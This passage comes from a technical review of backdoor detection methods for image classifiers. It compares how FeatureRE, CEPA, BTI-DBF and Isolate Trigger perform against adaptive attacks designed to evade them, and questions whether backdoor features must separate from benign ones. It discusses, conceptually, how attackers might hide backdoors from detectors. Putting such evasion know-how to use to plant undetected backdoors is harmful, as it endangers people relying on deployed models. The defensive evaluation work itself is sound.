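The FeatureRE, CEPA and BTI-DBF papers each include a test against an attacker who knows the method and trains the model to defeat it. The table labels these attacks "adapted". The Adap-Blend row shows a general attack on feature separation that Xu and colleagues included in the same test.

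| Method and attack | Clean accuracy | ASR | Result for the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| FeatureRE, ordinary patch | 94.34% | 99.98% | Detection accuracy of 98% |
| FeatureRE, adapted patch | 87.36% | 93.67% | Detection accuracy of 65% |
| CEPA, adapted patch | 83% | 75% | Detected at layer 5 |
| BTI-DBF, ordinary patch | 92.82% | 99.88% | ASR of 1.36% after unlearning, 1.23% after purification |
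| BTI-DBF, adapted patch | 92.52% | 99.98% | ASR of 0.78% after unlearning, 5.32% after purification |
| BTI-DBF, Adap-Blend | 94.68% | 81.46% | ASR of 1.85% after unlearning, 4.84% after purification |

FeatureRE's accuracy fell the most, to 65 per cent. If Wang and colleagues again used 20 clean and 20 backdoored models, and the detector still raised one false alarm, it caught seven of the 20 backdoors. The attack also lowered the model's clean accuracy by seven percentage points. A buyer would notice that drop on CIFAR-10, where ResNet18's usual accuracy is well known, but perhaps not on a private task with no published results.

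CEPA's test used one model. Li and colleagues had the attacker try to hide the backdoor in the penultimate layer, then ran the detector on layer 5. The true target class had a MAD score of 46.36 there, compared with 27.47 for an ordinary patch, so the adapted backdoor was easier to find at that layer. One likely reason is that the attacker had to poison half of the training set to reach even a 75 per cent ASR, whereas the ordinary patch used only 1.8 per cent. The result supports checking several layers, but Li and colleagues do not report a score for the penultimate layer, so it is unclear whether the attacker hid the backdoor there.

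The heavy poisoning may also explain the lost accuracy. In *BAN*, the clean accuracy of models with an ordinary patch backdoor fell from 93.48 per cent when the attacker poisoned 1 per cent of the data to 77.83 per cent at 50 per cent, although the attacker made no attempt to hide the backdoor.

BTI-DBF held up best, against attacks that barely reduced clean accuracy. Xu and colleagues suggest that features are hard to disguise and that the repeated rounds help. However, their adapted attack targeted a single mask computed in advance, while the defender computes new ones, so the result is little evidence of how BTI-DBF would fare against an attacker who keeps adjusting. They also measured only repair and purification, so an informed attacker might still get a backdoored model past BTI-DBF when it is used as a detector, especially since the original version missed most ordinary patch triggers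 in the *BAN* tests.

### Isolate Trigger

Sun and colleagues built Isolate Trigger to detect attacks designed to evade detection. They think most detectors fail because they search towards a target class and end up reproducing that class's own features. Isolate Trigger instead searches away from the image's current class. Given an image of a stop sign, it looks for whatever makes the model no longer classify the image as a stop sign, then records the new predicted class.

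In the first stage, called Steps, a generator learns a pattern that supports the image's correct class, and the detector subtracts that pattern from the image. If the model has a backdoor, the changed images should switch to the target class unusually often. For each source class, the detector sorts the possible new classes into two groups by how often the model assigns the changed images to them, and reports the classes in the more frequent group. This gives pairs of source and target classes without a separate search for each pair.

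The second stage sharpens the trigger. The defender trains a small clean model on the available data, then changes each location i in an image x slightly and computes

‖f(x) − f(xᵢ)‖ − ‖f_s(x) − f_s(xᵢ)‖

where xᵢ is the changed image, f the suspect model and f_s the clean one. Suppose that changing a pixel on a person's eye shifts the suspect model's output by 0.90 and the clean model's by 0.85. The difference is only 0.05, so the pixel probably belongs to an ordinary feature. A pixel under the trigger might give 0.50 and 0.10, a difference of 0.40. The detector keeps locations whose difference falls between two thresholds and repeats the search there.

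On a face recogniser, Isolate Trigger identified 99 per cent of the target classes for both CASSOCK, a source-specific attack, and HCB, which used a smile as the trigger. Neural Cleanse identified 95 per cent for CASSOCK and 72 per cent for HCB, while GangSweep identified 56 and 62 per cent. When the trigger was stripes on traffic signs, Isolate Trigger identified 83 per cent, barely more than GangSweep's 81. Sun and colleagues also planted four kinds of trigger in one face recogniser. Each had its own target, and all four also sent a few source classes to one shared target. Isolate Trigger identified 89 per cent of the target classes, and retraining reduced every attack success rate to below 3 per cent.

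These percentages describe classes within models that Sun and colleagues had backdoored, so they do not measure how often the detector would flag a clean model. On clean models, the detector found triggers that worked on 73.66 to 90.48 per cent of images. Sun and colleagues treat these triggers as natural backdoors worth repairing, but do not test whether the detector can distinguish them from planted ones.

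The comparison includes only Neural Cleanse, GangSweep and MESA, so FeatureRE, UNICORN and BTI-DBF might do as well on the same attacks. The tests also don't include an attack on Isolate Trigger itself. Its second stage assumes that the model responds less strongly to the trigger than to ordinary features, because attackers usually add a backdoor in a short round of extra training. That assumption may not hold if an attacker poisons the data from the start.

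### Does a backdoor have to separate its features?

Wang and colleagues argue that a backdoor cannot mix its features with benign ones without losing clean accuracy or ASR, and they cite the losses in their adaptive test as confirmation. If they are right, every successful backdoor's features are separate from benign ones by the time they reach the last convolutional layer.

The end of the network receives only the features, so it can classify a triggered dog as an airplane only if the trigger has changed the dog's features. But the change need not involve features that clean images don't use. In the five-feature example, suppose that an ordinary airplane has the features (0, 0, 5, 0, 0). A trigger that turns the dog's (2, 0, 1, 0.1, 0) into (0, 0, 5, 0, 0) works by giving the dog an airplane's features. Clean dogs and airplanes keep their own features, so clean accuracy does not have to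 fall. Training encourages this because triggered images and real airplanes have the same label. Later layers can therefore merge triggered images with real airplanes even if earlier layers kept them apart, which may be why CEPA found the chessboard trigger at layer 5 and missed it at layer 13.

Composite backdoors come close to a counterexample. In the angle measurements described earlier, a composite model looked almost the same as a clean one. Xu and colleagues attacked a different composite model, which had a clean accuracy of 92.79 per cent and an ASR of 97.10 per cent. Nothing suggests that similarity to a clean model made the attack fail.

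The adaptive results weaken the argument further. The adaptive attacker in FeatureRE lost some performance by hiding the backdoor, but an ASR of 93.67 per cent is still a successful attack in practice. That attacker also tried only one method, and another might lose less. Adap-Blend had a lower ASR than the ordinary patch, but its clean accuracy was no lower.

Backdoor features may be only weakly separated from benign ones even when the attacker does not aim for this. *BAN* measured how badly a model classifies clean images from its suspect features alone, where a high loss means that those features are distinct from the benign ones. For an ordinary patch, the loss was 4.27 when the attacker poisoned half of the training set and 0.17 when the attacker poisoned 1 per cent. Poisoning 1 per cent also produced the better attack, with an ASR of 98.69 per cent and much higher clean accuracy. A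 low loss could mean that the mask search failed to isolate features that are separate, but a detector that relies on the same search faces the same difficulty. Detection can still succeed when the loss is low, since BTI-DBF* caught 18 of 20 patch backdoors at a poisoning rate of 5 per cent, where the loss was 0.35.
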